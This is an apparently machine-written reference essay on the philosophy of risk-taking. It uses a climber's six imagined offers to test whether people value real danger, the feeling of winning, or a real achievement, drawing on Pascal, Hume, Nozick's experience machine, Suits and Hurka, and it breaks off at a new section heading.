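# Do people value the risk of permanent loss, or only the feeling of winning against it?

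## What is being asked, and six offers that separate the answers

People sometimes take risks they could easily avoid, such as climbing without ropes, betting money they cannot spare, or playing games in which a single error erases months of progress. Philosophers have variously proposed that such people value the excitement, the success, the danger itself, or a life in which they can lose things for good. One of the oldest examples, from Blaise Pascal's *Pensées* (unfinished at his death in 1662; modernised English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2020), is a man who enjoys playing cards every day for small stakes.

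Pascal says that the man would be miserable if he were given each morning the money he could win that day, on condition that he not play, and bored if he were made to play for nothing. He concludes that the man needs to get worked up, and that to do so he must trick himself into thinking he would be happy to win the sum he would refuse as payment for not playing. Pascal compares him to children who are frightened by a face they blackened themselves. He adds that hunters spend a day chasing a hare they would not accept as a gift. He thinks people need such diversions because they cannot bear to sit quietly and think about their weak and mortal condition. Even a king, he says, would be wretched if left alone with nothing to do.

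A man who refuses a hare as a gift may still care a great deal about one he has caught, so the example does not establish Pascal's conclusion that people want the chase and not the quarry. Similarly, the card player's refusal of the morning payment shows that he does not play for the money, but he may still care about winning.

The example also leaves open whether the stake has to be real. When the man plays for money, he can win or lose, he believes he can, and he is excited. Pascal never considers a player who wrongly believes there is money on the table. His remark about self-deception suggests that belief would be enough, but he does not argue for it. Playing for nothing also removes both the possible gain and the possible loss, so we can't tell from the man's boredom which one he misses.

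David Hume made a similar pair of observations in "Of curiosity, or the love of truth", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), but explained them differently. He thought the pleasure of hunting lies in the movement, attention, difficulty and uncertainty, but the hunter must also have some idea that the catch is useful. A rich man will happily spend hours hunting half a dozen woodcock while ignoring ten times the profit elsewhere, yet he takes no satisfaction in shooting crows, which nobody eats. Hume explains gambling the same way. Many people turn down a sure gain in order to play, so the money alone does not please them, but they also get no pleasure from playing without money. He compares the two ingredients to two clear liquids that turn opaque and coloured when mixed.

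Hume's explanation is that a stake makes the player attend to the game, and the difficulty and sudden reverses of fortune then keep his attention. He adds that anyone who pursues an end with passion comes to care about the end too, even if the passion began with the pursuit, which is why a hunter who despises the meat is still sorry to miss the bird.

The comparison with the liquids can be read in two ways. On the first, the stake only causes the pleasure, so anything else that held the player's attention equally well, including a false belief about the stake, would work too. On the second, the stake is part of what the player enjoys, so a game with a pretended stake would be a different and lesser thing even if he never found out. Hume's talk of attention favours the causal reading. But he was explaining where a pleasure comes from, and someone can accept his whole explanation and still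 ask whether pleasure is all that the player cares about.

### Risk, loss, winning and kinds of value

Several words in that question need defining before it can have a clear answer. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Risk* (2007) separates five technical senses of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. In this report, risk means a chance of loss, and its size depends on how likely and how bad the loss would be. A driver who reads messages on the motorway runs a risk in this sense, however relaxed he feels. *A Plea for Risk* (Ebert and Robertson, 2013), a defence of mountaineering, uses the word in much the same way and distinguishes risk from the feeling of being out of control.

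A person can also be afraid without being at risk. The encyclopedia's example is a grass snake. Someone who does not know whether the snake is poisonous is uncertain, and may well be frightened, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison.

Permanent loss is loss that nobody can undo or make good. A house fire that destroys the only photograph of someone's dead mother causes a permanent loss, whereas a burnt toaster can be replaced. The usual technical measure of risk, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, can hide this difference. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £10,000 and a certain bill for £10 both have an expected loss of £10, and that figure doesn't show whether the person could ever recover from losing £10,000. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, point to evidence that this measure is a fairly recent technical notion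 with no direct connection to ordinary judgements of risk.

The win is success at something one could have failed at, such as a driving test. The feeling of winning is the experience of tension, relief and triumph. A candidate who fails the test but receives someone else's pass letter by mistake still gets the feeling. One who passes but never hears the result has won without it.

A thing can also have value in three ways. A bus ticket has instrumental value because it is worth having only for the journey it brings about. The bitterness of coffee has constitutive value. Few people seek out bitterness, but it is part of what coffee drinkers enjoy, and a drink without it would be a different good. Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports Christine Korsgaard's example of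 a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Its owner cooks with it, but she would think a plain pan less good even if it fried equally well.

The chance of failing is different from the chance of losing something for good, though discussions of risk often treat them as the same. Someone doing a crossword may fail without losing anything, while a patient waiting for a biopsy result may lose her life but has no task to succeed or fail at. A climber without a rope faces both risks at once, so her case cannot show which of them attracts her. The card player is bored when he plays for nothing, even though he can still lose the hand, so the chance of failing is not enough for him. But the stakes he misses are small and he could win them back the next day, so his boredom is not evidence that he wants to risk a permanent loss.

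### Six offers to a climber

Imaginary cases can separate the risk of permanent loss from the feeling of winning against it, which occur together in real cases. The cases here were devised for this reference. Suppose a skilled climber wants to climb a hard rock face alone, and one attempt in two hundred ends in a fall. A year beforehand, she hears six offers and says how much of what she cares about each one contains. She then forgets the conversation, so an offer can include something she must not know about on the day of the climb.

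- The gift: she receives the medal, the money and the public credit for the ascent, and does not climb.
- The simulation: a machine gives her the experience of climbing the face, and she believes it is real while it lasts. The machine supplies the success, so her skill makes no difference.
- The hidden net: she climbs the real face. A net that would catch her safely hangs below, out of sight, and she never learns of it.
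- The known net: she climbs the same face above the same net, and knows that it is there.
- The unprotected climb: she climbs the real face, and a fall would kill her.
- The lottery: she draws one of two hundred tickets. One of them kills her. The others bring her nothing.

The simulation resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its user any experiences she likes. The climber's skill plays no part in it, because a simulator that responded to her skill, as a video game does, would give her something real to succeed at and would no longer separate the feeling of winning from actually winning. The lottery addresses a charge against climbers that Ebert and Robertson discuss, that accepting dangers skill cannot remove is no better than gambling with one's life.

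The table shows how much of the good each offer contains under five views of what the good is. The entries for climbs cover only those in which she does not fall. The table leaves out the harm of dying, so it does not determine which offer she should accept.

| What counts | Gift | Simulation | Hidden net | Known net | Unprotected climb | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rewards | All | None | All | Most or all | All | None |
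| Only the feeling | Little | All | All | Less | All | Fear and relief, no triumph |
| The real win | None | None | All | All | All | None |
| The win, with danger as part of the good | None | None | Part | Part | All | None |
| Risk for its own sake | None | None | None | None | Some | Some |

Someone who climbs only for the rewards should be delighted with the gift. Pascal thought this motive was common, and wrote that people care more about being thought to have a virtue than about having it. If only the feeling counts, the simulation and the hidden net are as good as the unprotected climb and safer, so a climber who insists on climbing unprotected is mistaken about her own good. If she wants the real win, the simulation doesn't provide it, but the hidden net gives her everything she wants. If danger is part of what makes the climb good, the unprotected climb has something that the hidden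 net lacks, but the lottery is still worthless because it involves no achievement that danger could be part of. The lottery does bring fear and relief, which are part of the feeling, but the chance of death in itself counts in its favour only if risk has final value. Even then, the lottery may not contain enough good to be worth a ticket.

A person can hold more than one of these views. She may want the feeling and the win, and also put some weight on the danger. Comparing offers in pairs is therefore more informative than asking for her favourite. The hidden net differs from the simulation because her deeds are real. The known net differs from the hidden net in what she believes, and therefore in what she feels and perhaps in how boldly she climbs.

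Suppose she turns down the known net in favour of the unprotected climb. Real climbers face this choice, and it is hard to interpret because the known net both removes the danger and dulls the feeling. She might refuse it because she loves the danger or because she loves the thrill.

In every offer that involves danger, bad luck means death, so the offers cannot distinguish a climber who values danger in general from one who specifically values risking a loss she could never recover from. To tell them apart, we would need to vary the consequence of a fall, from a bruise to the loss of a year's savings to death. A single climb also can't reveal much about whether a whole life needs things in it that can be lost.

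### Why the hidden net is the decisive comparison

In 199 attempts out of 200 she does not fall. In any one of those attempts, she makes the same moves on the same holds whether the hidden net or bare ground is below her. She is equally afraid, and she shows the same courage, because courage depends on the danger she believes she is in. She reaches the top either way. The net never touches her, and its only bearing on her climb is that she would have lived if she had slipped. The difference between the two climbs is therefore a modal fact, a fact about what could have happened rather than what did.

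Philosophers disagree about how such facts enter into risk. The usual account defines risk in terms of probability. Duncan Pritchard instead proposes that an event is risky when it happens in close possible worlds, meaning situations only slightly different from the actual one. One objection, from the encyclopedia's entry on risk, is that it is far from clear how to define the distance between worlds. Ebert (2026), in a talk also called *Varieties of Risk*, argues that the modal conception is ill-suited to the role a notion of risk has to play. The dispute makes no difference for the climber. Above bare ground, she is at risk on both accounts, because her chance of a fatal fall is one in two hundred and a small slip would be enough to cause it. Neither account puts her at risk of that death when she is above the net.

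It may be reasonable to care about a difference of this kind even though nothing that happened to her was different, because people do value things for facts that lie outside the things themselves. The encyclopedia's entry on value cites Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be good for its own sake although an identical pen would not be. In *A Distinction in Value*, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen defend the general claim that what a thing is worth for its own sake need not depend on its internal properties. The pen example only partly supports the lover of danger, because the pen's history really happened. Friendship is a closer parallel, since most people would care whether a friend would have stood by them in a disaster, even if no disaster ever came.

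A defender of the real win might reply that the two climbs are different achievements, since only one is an ascent without protection. Whether they are different depends on the climber's aim. If she wanted to reach the top by her own skill, she did so both times. If she wanted to reach the top where a fall would kill her, danger was part of the success she wanted, and the defender has switched to the view that danger is part of the good.

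If she would rather have the net, that does not refute the view that danger is part of the good, because the net might save her life. Let *d* be the value that danger adds to a completed climb, and *L* how much worse dying is than landing in the net and going home. By expected value, the unprotected climb is better only if (199/200)*d* is greater than (1/200)*L*, which means that *d* must be more than 1/199 of *L*. A climber could sincerely value the danger, but by much less than that. It is more informative to ask whether, looking back on a climb without a fall, she would find anything missing if there had been a net.

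If she says yes, she may only dislike having been tricked. Replacing the net with a deep snowdrift that nobody put there or knows about removes the trick. She may also be imagining the disappointment of finding out, although in this case she never does. Her answer counts against the view that the feeling is all she wants only if something still seems to her to be missing when there is no deceiver and no discovery.

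## The view that people want the feeling

On this view, a climber goes up a rock face without a rope for the feeling of winning, and the danger matters only because it produces that feeling. She would lose nothing if she could have exactly the same experience in safety.

Defenders of the view have a good explanation for why people often choose a dangerous thrill over a safe one, even though that choice looks like evidence against the view. To feel what an unprotected climber feels, a person has to believe that she could die, and she cannot simply decide to believe it while looking down at a net. The most reliable way to believe it is to be in danger. Someone who cares only about the feeling may therefore run a real risk and wish she did not have to, much as a person who only wants to be warm still pays for fuel.

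### How fear becomes enjoyable

People usually avoid fear, so the view also has to explain why anyone would seek it out. In *The dangerous edge* (1992), the psychologist Michael Apter proposed that people can experience bodily arousal as either anxiety or excitement. They feel excitement when they have what he calls a protective frame, a sense that nothing serious can happen to them, and anxiety when they lack one.

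In *Why Do People Enjoy Watching Natural Disasters and Human Violence on Television?*, Portell and Mullet (2014) explain how the frame fits into reversal theory, Apter's wider account of motivation. The frame belongs to a playful state of mind, in which a person cares more about the activity than about its goal. In the opposite, serious state, she cares most about the goal and is aware of what could go wrong, so arousal is unpleasant. A sudden switch to the serious state can turn excitement into anxiety while her heart keeps pounding.

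A protective frame is a feeling of safety, which can be mistaken. Apter discusses people who learned too late that they were not safe, and gives the example of going over Niagara Falls in a barrel. His theory therefore applies to real danger as well as to fairground rides. A climber who trusts her own hands may feel safe enough to enjoy her arousal on a cliff that could kill her. She needs to sense a threat and feel protected from it, but neither the threat nor the protection has to be real.

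One test of the theory, *Why do people perform thrilling activities?* (2004), compared the feelings of 46 people just before and just after a frightening ride on a cable. Their anxiety fell and their excitement rose. A control group of 30 people filled in the same questionnaire twice in a safe place, two minutes apart. The results fit a switch from anxiety to excitement, but the riders were already safe when they answered the second time. Their excitement may have been relief that the ride was over, so the study doesn't show whether they enjoyed the danger during the ride.

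Portell and Mullet studied people who were in no danger. They asked 153 students in Barcelona to rank fifteen situations by how threatening they would be in real life, and then to rank television programmes about the same situations by interest. On average, the students found being trapped in a lift during an earthquake the most threatening and cycling through quiet streets the least. The earthquake programme came fifth for interest and the cycling programme last. Interest also depended on things other than threat, since the most interesting programme was about people on drugs, which ranked only seventh for threat. Some students disliked frightening programmes because they found the events stressful even on a screen, as Apter's theory predicts for people whose frame fails.

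In *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism*, Rozin, Guillot and colleagues (2013) explain the enjoyment of fear in a similar way. Benign masochism is their name for enjoying a sensation that the body wrongly treats as a threat, such as the burn of chilli. They think the pleasure comes from realising that there is no real danger, which gives a sense of "mind over body". They note that dogs and pigs in rural Mexico regularly eat chilli in leftovers without coming to like it, and take this as evidence that the pleasure requires a kind of thought most animals lack.

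Rozin and colleagues asked 243 American students and 147 people recruited online how much they liked 29 things that are unpleasant at first. Among the students, 74 per cent rated thrill rides above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and half did the same for the pounding heart that comes with being frightened. Of the online participants who answered a question about roller coasters, 59 per cent agreed that their favourite was the scariest they could put up with, as did 82 per cent of those who liked thrill rides. These last two percentages are rough, because fewer than 60 people answered each question.

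Roller coasters offer intense fear with very little danger, so their popularity is good evidence that people can want the fear without the danger. But Rozin and colleagues deliberately left truly dangerous activities, such as climbing cliffs, out of their survey. They presume that people enjoy those for the same reason as the activities they surveyed, but concede that parachuting and cliff climbing may not count as benign. People who choose real danger may want something that roller coaster riders do not.

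The idea of mind over body, which Rozin and colleagues describe as a type of mastery, also complicates this view. Part of a rider's pleasure in having kept her nerve may come from a real win over her fear. Someone who thinks people want the feeling can reply that she would be just as pleased if she only believed she had kept her nerve. The survey does not separate the pleasure of keeping one's nerve from the pleasure of believing one has.

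### Haunted houses and the right amount of fear

In *Playing With Fear*, Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues studied how enjoyment varies with the level of fear in 110 visitors to a haunted house, aged between 12 and 57. They fitted the visitors with heart-rate monitors, filmed them at the most frightening moments and asked them about their experience. Enjoyment was highest at a moderate level of fear and lower on either side.

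The heart-rate data had a similar pattern. Visitors with larger swings in heart rate reported more fear, in a linear relationship. Enjoyment was related to small fluctuations in heart rate and was again highest in the middle of the range. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people enjoy fear when the changes in their arousal are "just right". The Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear* adds that the line between fun and an unpleasant experience can vary from person to person.

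It is not clear why enjoyment falls when fear gets too strong. Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, asks whether people become overwhelmed, stop recognising that they are safe, or dislike the physical symptoms. Apter's theory favours the second explanation, since a visitor who forgets that she is safe has lost her protective frame.

In another haunted-house study, *Adrenaline junkies and white-knucklers* (2019), researchers invited 280 visitors to focus on either maximising or minimising their fear. The maximisers reported stronger fear, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. This counts against a crude version of the view, in which more fear is always better. In a more careful version, people want a certain pattern of tension and relief, and adjust their fear to get it. An early experiment described in *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*,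 a review of research on horror films, gives some support to the idea that relief matters. Viewers liked suspenseful programmes more when the ending resolved the suspense, although they also liked those that left it unresolved.

Both haunted-house studies took place in an attraction built to be safe. The researchers compared different levels of fear but not of danger, so their results do not show whether real danger would have added anything.

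### Suspense depends on what a person believes

The economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, proposed a precise definition of one of the feelings in question. A moment is more suspenseful when a person's beliefs about the outcome are likely to change more in the next moment. Let μₜ be the probability that she gives to winning at time *t*. Suspense at that time is then

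E[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)²],

the average squared change in her belief that she expects in the next moment. She cannot expect her belief to move in one direction rather than the other, because she would already have moved it, so this quantity is the variance of her next belief.

Suppose she is watching a match that the next point will decide. If the odds are even, her belief will move by 0.5, to either 1 or 0, so suspense is 0.5², or 0.25. If her side has a nine in ten chance, her belief will probably rise by 0.1, but it may fall by 0.9. Suspense is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. When the result is certain, suspense is zero. It is also low when an uncertain result is still far off. If the next point will move her belief from 0.5 to only 0.6 or 0.4, suspense is 0.01.

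*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment that tested this definition with a card game based on blackjack. The definition helped explain how suspenseful participants found the game.

Now suppose the climber is about to make the one move on which she could fall, and she believes it has a one in two hundred chance of killing her. Her suspense about whether she will live is 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.005. A hidden net reduces her actual chance of dying to zero, but her suspense is still about 0.005 because the definition uses only her beliefs. If she knows about the net, she is certain both before and after the move that she will live, so her suspense is zero.

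The known net does not remove all suspense, because she may still fall and fail to reach the top. Her suspense about that is also about 0.005, since the chance of a fall is the same. The simple definition leaves out how much an outcome matters, so it makes the deadly move fifty times less suspenseful than tossing a coin for a penny, which is hard to believe. A natural fix is to measure changes in how good she expects the outcome to be, instead of changes in its probability. Because these changes are squared, large stakes get extra weight, and the deadly move would be as suspenseful as a coin toss if living mattered only about seven times as much to her as the stake on the toss. With this fix, the known net still removes most of her suspense and the hidden net removes none.

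A defender of the feeling needs this result, since it means that the climber can have suspense without danger. It also explains why she cannot get suspense by choosing a net that she will remember. But fear is different from suspense. Roller coaster riders' hearts pound although they are confident of surviving, so a climber above a net she knows about may still be afraid of the drop. If she was too frightened to enjoy the climb without a net, knowing she is safe might even make it more enjoyable.

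### Nozick's experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) makes the best-known argument that people want more than feelings. Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is floating in a tank with electrodes attached. She can choose in advance what she will experience for the rest of her life. If only feelings matter, she should plug in. Many readers would refuse, and Nozick takes this as a sign that other things matter to them.

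A reader might refuse to enter the machine because she expects a life of guaranteed success to be dull. Nozick addressed this worry in a later version from 1989, which the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *The Experience Machine* quotes in full. In this version, the user forgets having entered the machine and can have it choose at random among preselected outcomes. A climber in the machine would not know whether she would reach the top, so she could feel all the suspense of a real climb.

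Philosophers have mostly used the case to argue against theories of well-being, which try to explain what makes a life good for the person living it. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* explains that they must then argue that people care about reality because it is in fact good for them. A claim about what climbers want needs less support. If a climber cares whether her ascent was real, the feeling is not all she wants, even if a real ascent makes her life no better.

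### What happens when the question changes

Several researchers have tested whether people refuse the machine for the reason Nozick thought they did. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 case to first-year university students, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found a smaller majority for reality with a shorter version of the case.

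Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people were only attached to the life they already had. Psychologists call this status quo bias when the attachment is unreasonable. He reversed the case by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. He told one group of 24 that a maximum-security prison awaited them outside, told another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and told a third nothing about their real lives. Only three people in the prison group chose reality. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* cites this result as evidence of status quo bias without mentioning the prison, but people without that bias could also prefer a pleasant life to prison.

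Weijers tried to remove the bias more directly. In his version, a stranger named Boris has already spent half his time in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. A small majority of participants thought Boris should enter it permanently.

Weijers (2018) later examined whether people stay out of the machine because of their relationships, in *Experience Machine Experiments*. He told one group that their family and friends had all decided to enter their own machines, and many more people in that group said it would be best to enter. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. Richard Rowland (2017) described two equally pleasant lives, one real and one in a machine, and asked which a stranger should choose.

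| Choice | Researchers | Share choosing reality, or refusing the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | Weijers | 84% |
| Enter the machine, shorter version | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Take a pill | Hindriks and Douven | 47% |
| Leave the machine for prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Let a stranger enter who has spent half his time there | Weijers | 45% |
| Enter a machine while family and friends stay outside | Weijers | 58% |
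| Enter a machine after family and friends enter their own | Weijers | 32% |
| Choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger | Rowland | Over 90% |

Status quo bias explains some of this variation, but probably not most of it. Weijers broke down the 40-point difference between his results for Nozick's case and for Boris. Removing irrelevant details from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and making the starting point neutral for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken attachment to the status quo, so the bias could account for 12 to 24 of the 40 points. Weijers had argued in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias was the best explanation for refusing the machine. By 2013 he concluded more cautiously that the least biased version of the case gives no strong evidence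 for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being.

Relationships seem to matter at least as much. The share of people who would stay out of the machine fell by 26 points when their family and friends were entering machines too. The pill is harder to interpret, because someone who takes it remains in the real world and loses only the fit between her feelings and her circumstances. Rowland's result is the most favourable to Nozick, but his participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what someone who cares only about the feeling would say.

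According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, about a third of those who refused to enter the machine in Weijers's test of Nozick's case ignored something the case stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr (2018) found that philosophers who chose reality made this sort of mistake about as often as other people did. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard now cites aversion to risk, alongside status quo bias, as a possible reason for refusing. If he is right, some people refuse because they consider the machine dangerous, and their refusal is poor evidence that they value danger.

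### Why refusing the machine does not show what the climber wants

Nozick's machine takes away both the real win and the real risk. A climber in the tank has not climbed anything and could not have fallen. She also loses her friends, the rock and any effect on the world. If she refuses the machine and the biases don't explain her refusal, she probably wants something besides the feeling, but it could be any of the things the machine takes away.

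Nozick's choice is also for life, whereas the climber's simulation lasts only one climb. A person can refuse to spend her life in a machine and still enjoy an afternoon on a roller coaster without being inconsistent. The short simulation is a better test of what the climber wants from climbing, because she can accept it without abandoning her family or her ordinary life.

The test would be more informative if the designers could let her own skill determine whether she reaches the top, and could make a simulated fall actually kill her. If she refuses the original simulation but accepts one that responds to her skill, she wanted a real win. If she insists on the deadly version, even though she would believe the safe one was equally dangerous, she wants the danger as well. If she refuses every version, she may want something else that only a real cliff provides.

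Weijers's surveys roughly test the first change. In 2011 he told participants that Boris still made autonomous decisions in the machine and strove for his goals. In 2012 he told a second group that it only felt that way to Boris. About 60 per cent of the first group (75 out of 124) thought Boris should enter, compared with 55 per cent of the second. If people cared a great deal about real striving, far fewer of the second group should have thought so. But the groups were made up of different students, and with samples of this size a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

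## The view that people want a real win against real difficulty

On this view, the climber wants to have climbed the face by her own skill when she could have failed. *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) gives the example of a dream job, which is more satisfying and more worthwhile when someone gets it through hard work and talent than through nepotism. A man who never learns that his uncle got him the job with a phone call may be just as proud as a woman who earned hers, so the difference isn't only in how they feel.

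The woman could have failed to get the job, but rejection would not have ruined her life, and she could have applied elsewhere. People who hold this view think that a win requires the possibility of failure, but not of permanent loss. They would therefore reject the simulation, but value a climb above a net as highly as the same climb above bare ground.

### Suits's definition of a game

Games are useful for examining this motive because reaching a game's goal is often worth nothing in itself. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka explains the longer version of the definition in his half of *Games and the Good* (2006), a two-part paper with John Tasioulas.

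First, the player has a goal she could describe and reach without playing the game. In golf, the goal is for the ball to be in the hole, and in mountaineering, it is to be standing on the summit. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, meaning game. Second, constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. The golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and the mountaineer may not take a helicopter. Third, the player accepts the rules because they make the game possible, which Suits calls the lusory attitude. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, because he would rather use the machine.

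In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) separates three goals that a runner can have at once: crossing the line first, winning, and taking part in the race. A runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first without winning, so winning depends on how she gets to the line as well as when.

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) imagines being in a labyrinth when a friend offers him a lift out by helicopter. He would accept if he only wanted to be outside, but decline if he wanted to find his own way out. A climber who turns down the gift of a medal and public credit may do so for the same reason.

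Danger is not part of Suits's definition of a game. He describes a high-jumper who abandons his jump because he sees that the bar is at the edge of a precipice. The jumper's refusal to jump shows only that high-jumping is not the most important thing in his life. High-jumping is a game because he also refuses to use a ladder or a catapult to get over the bar.

A rule against ropes is therefore unusual. A rope that hangs slack until the climber falls helps her reach the top only by calming her or letting her try again after a fall, not by pulling her up the face. Banning it makes the game harder by removing that help. A rule against hidden nets would not make a successful climb any harder, because a net she does not know about cannot calm her, and she needs no second try if she never falls.

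Suits discusses one deadly game, Russian roulette. He says games of pure chance almost fit his definition, but they exercise hope and fear instead of skill. He suspects they appeal especially to people too bored to learn a skill. He says watching someone sweat as the chamber turns arouses morbid fascination but no admiration. Someone who wants a real win can say the same about the lottery offered to the climber.

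### Why difficulty might be good

Suits thought people play games to use abilities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use, such as a good golf swing. Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves. He points out that tying a shoelace is not an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and that building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. Difficulty seems to explain both judgements. He also thinks the experience machine deprives its users of achievement, which he understands as realising a goal in the world with a justified belief that one would.

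Hurka illustrates the value of complex achievements with a simple sum. Each goal that a person achieves without relying on luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose the climber reaches the top by way of two ledges, and has to make two hard moves to reach each ledge. The four moves are worth 1 unit each, the two ledges 3 each and the top 7, for a total of 17, compared with 7 for seven unconnected goals.

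If a storm turns her back just below the top, she loses the 7 units for the top and keeps 10. Hurka accepts this sort of result. When two people go through the same process and bad luck stops one at the end, he thinks the other has done something more valuable. His sum therefore counts success but not what would have happened if the climber had slipped, so a completed climb is worth 17 with or without a net.

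The sum also leaves out much of what makes climbing hard. Hurka admits that it does not cover brute strength, and that he is unsure why people admire strength in weightlifting but not the physical challenge of a pie-eating contest. It doesn't count nerve either, because being frightened adds no steps to a climb.

Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product (*Featured Philosop-her*, 2016, summarizing her book *Achievement*). The product need not be valuable, since there is no value in simply being on top of a mountain. Winning at chess is an achievement because it is difficult, unlike winning the lottery. The competence requirement rules out flukes. In Bradford's later paper *Failure*, a man who has never played golf swings while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole, but he has not achieved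 a hole-in-one. But she allows that real achievements, such as the development of penicillin, can involve a good deal of luck.

Bradford explains the value of difficulty with perfectionism, the theory that it is good for people to exercise the abilities most characteristic of human beings. She counts the will as one of these abilities. Doing something difficult takes intense effort, which exercises the will.

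In *On Being Difficult* (2019), Hasko von Kriegstein objects that effort can't be the only measure of difficulty. He may try as hard in his football matches as Lionel Messi does, but Messi achieves more, partly because he does more difficult things. A great violinist can also play a famously hard piece without effort, and the performance still seems to be an achievement. Von Kriegstein therefore proposes that one kind of difficulty is a low probability of success for people in general, rather than for the person doing it. He accepts that effort probably matters too.

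Bradford also explains how someone can fail without suffering a permanent loss. A runner may aim to match or beat last year's time, and to avoid running slower. If she runs slower, she fails, which Bradford thinks is bad in itself because it is the outcome she was trying to prevent. If a tornado stops the race, she neither succeeds nor fails. She can't undo a slow race, but she can make up for it next year.

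Some failures are still worse than others. Missing the qualifying time for the Boston marathon is worse than running the same time elsewhere, because it also keeps the runner out of the marathon. Bradford thinks a goal's importance affects the value of success in the same way. So stakes can matter to someone who wants a real win, but they matter because of how important the goal is to her, and she can have an important goal without risking a permanent loss.

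### Wanting to win and wanting the struggle

Someone can try hard to win without caring much whether she does. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes playing in order to win from striving play, in which a player adopts the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Of two friends who play tennis every week, one might be happy with an easy win, while the other would rather lose a close match than win an easy one. The second friend still has to try for every point, because otherwise the match won't be close.

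Nguyen thinks that much of the value of striving play comes from the aesthetic experiences it offers. In a symposium on Nguyen's work, Hurka agrees that people have these experiences and that they are worth having, but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. Unlike Hurka, Tasioulas argues in his half of *Games and the Good* that the main good in games is play. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he thinks achievement in a game has value only if playing it is already good in some way.

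A player can want both the win and the struggle. Hurka's example is the baseball player Pete Rose, whom people disliked for what he would do to win. Near the end of a famous World Series game in 1975, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost the game, and he said much the same thing afterwards.

Nguyen's distinction allows for another possibility besides wanting to win and wanting to be at risk, which is wanting to struggle. A climber who ignores an easy path to the summit and goes up the face may not care about danger, or even much about the summit. She may want a struggle, which the path does not offer. Pascal's hunter, who would not accept the hare as a gift, could be the same. He has to want the hare while he is chasing it, but he may have taken up that aim for the sake of the chase.

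If the climber wants only the experience of struggling, she wants a feeling, and the simulation could give her that. If she wants the struggle itself, she needs a real rock face that she could fail to climb. She has no obvious reason to want a deadly drop in either case. She can adopt the aim of reaching the top for a day and give it up if she fails, but she can't do the same with staying alive, because she wanted to live before the climb and will still want to afterwards. The drop may make her try harder, but a more difficult route could do that too.

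### Yudkowsky's "High Challenge"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applies similar ideas to whole lives in his essay "High Challenge" (2008). He imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games to avoid boredom. They use programs to help them with the difficult parts, until someone points out that making the games easier would be simpler. In the end, they just stare at a screen showing that they have won.

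Yudkowsky concludes that people need some goals that are good to pursue, not just good to satisfy. He describes this as valuing "4D states", which are whole courses of events, instead of "3D states", which are the way things are at one moment. Suppose two women are standing on a summit with the same aching legs and the same memories of a hard climb, but one of them never climbed, and a machine gave her the aches and memories a minute ago. Someone who values only the present state of things must rank their situations equally, while someone who values courses of events can prefer the situation of the woman who climbed.

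Yudkowsky uses the example of a race. He thinks it matters that a runner's competitors are real, that she relies on her own skill and willpower, and that she has a "real chance to win or lose". He says the result can still be physically determined, as long as no outside power has chosen her as the winner.

It is unclear how strictly to take that condition. Suppose a runner's only rival has secretly agreed to stumble if she falls behind, but she leads all the way and he never needs to. She could not have lost, yet she seems to have won by her own running. A defender of the real win can say that she could still have failed in the way that matters, by needing his help. But some people will feel that the agreement spoils her win even though he never acted on it. They care about what could have happened as well as what did, so they can't dismiss a climber's preference for bare ground merely because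 it too concerns what might have happened.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals whose results matter far more than the pursuit. If someone has worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer and an alien superintelligence offers her one for thirty dollars, he says she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have solving the problem. He does not discuss dangerous sports, but staying alive looks like another goal of this kind. A climber who accepts his exception therefore has a good reason to use a net, which protects her life and still leaves her to do the climbing.

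### One chess game, played for nothing and for one's life

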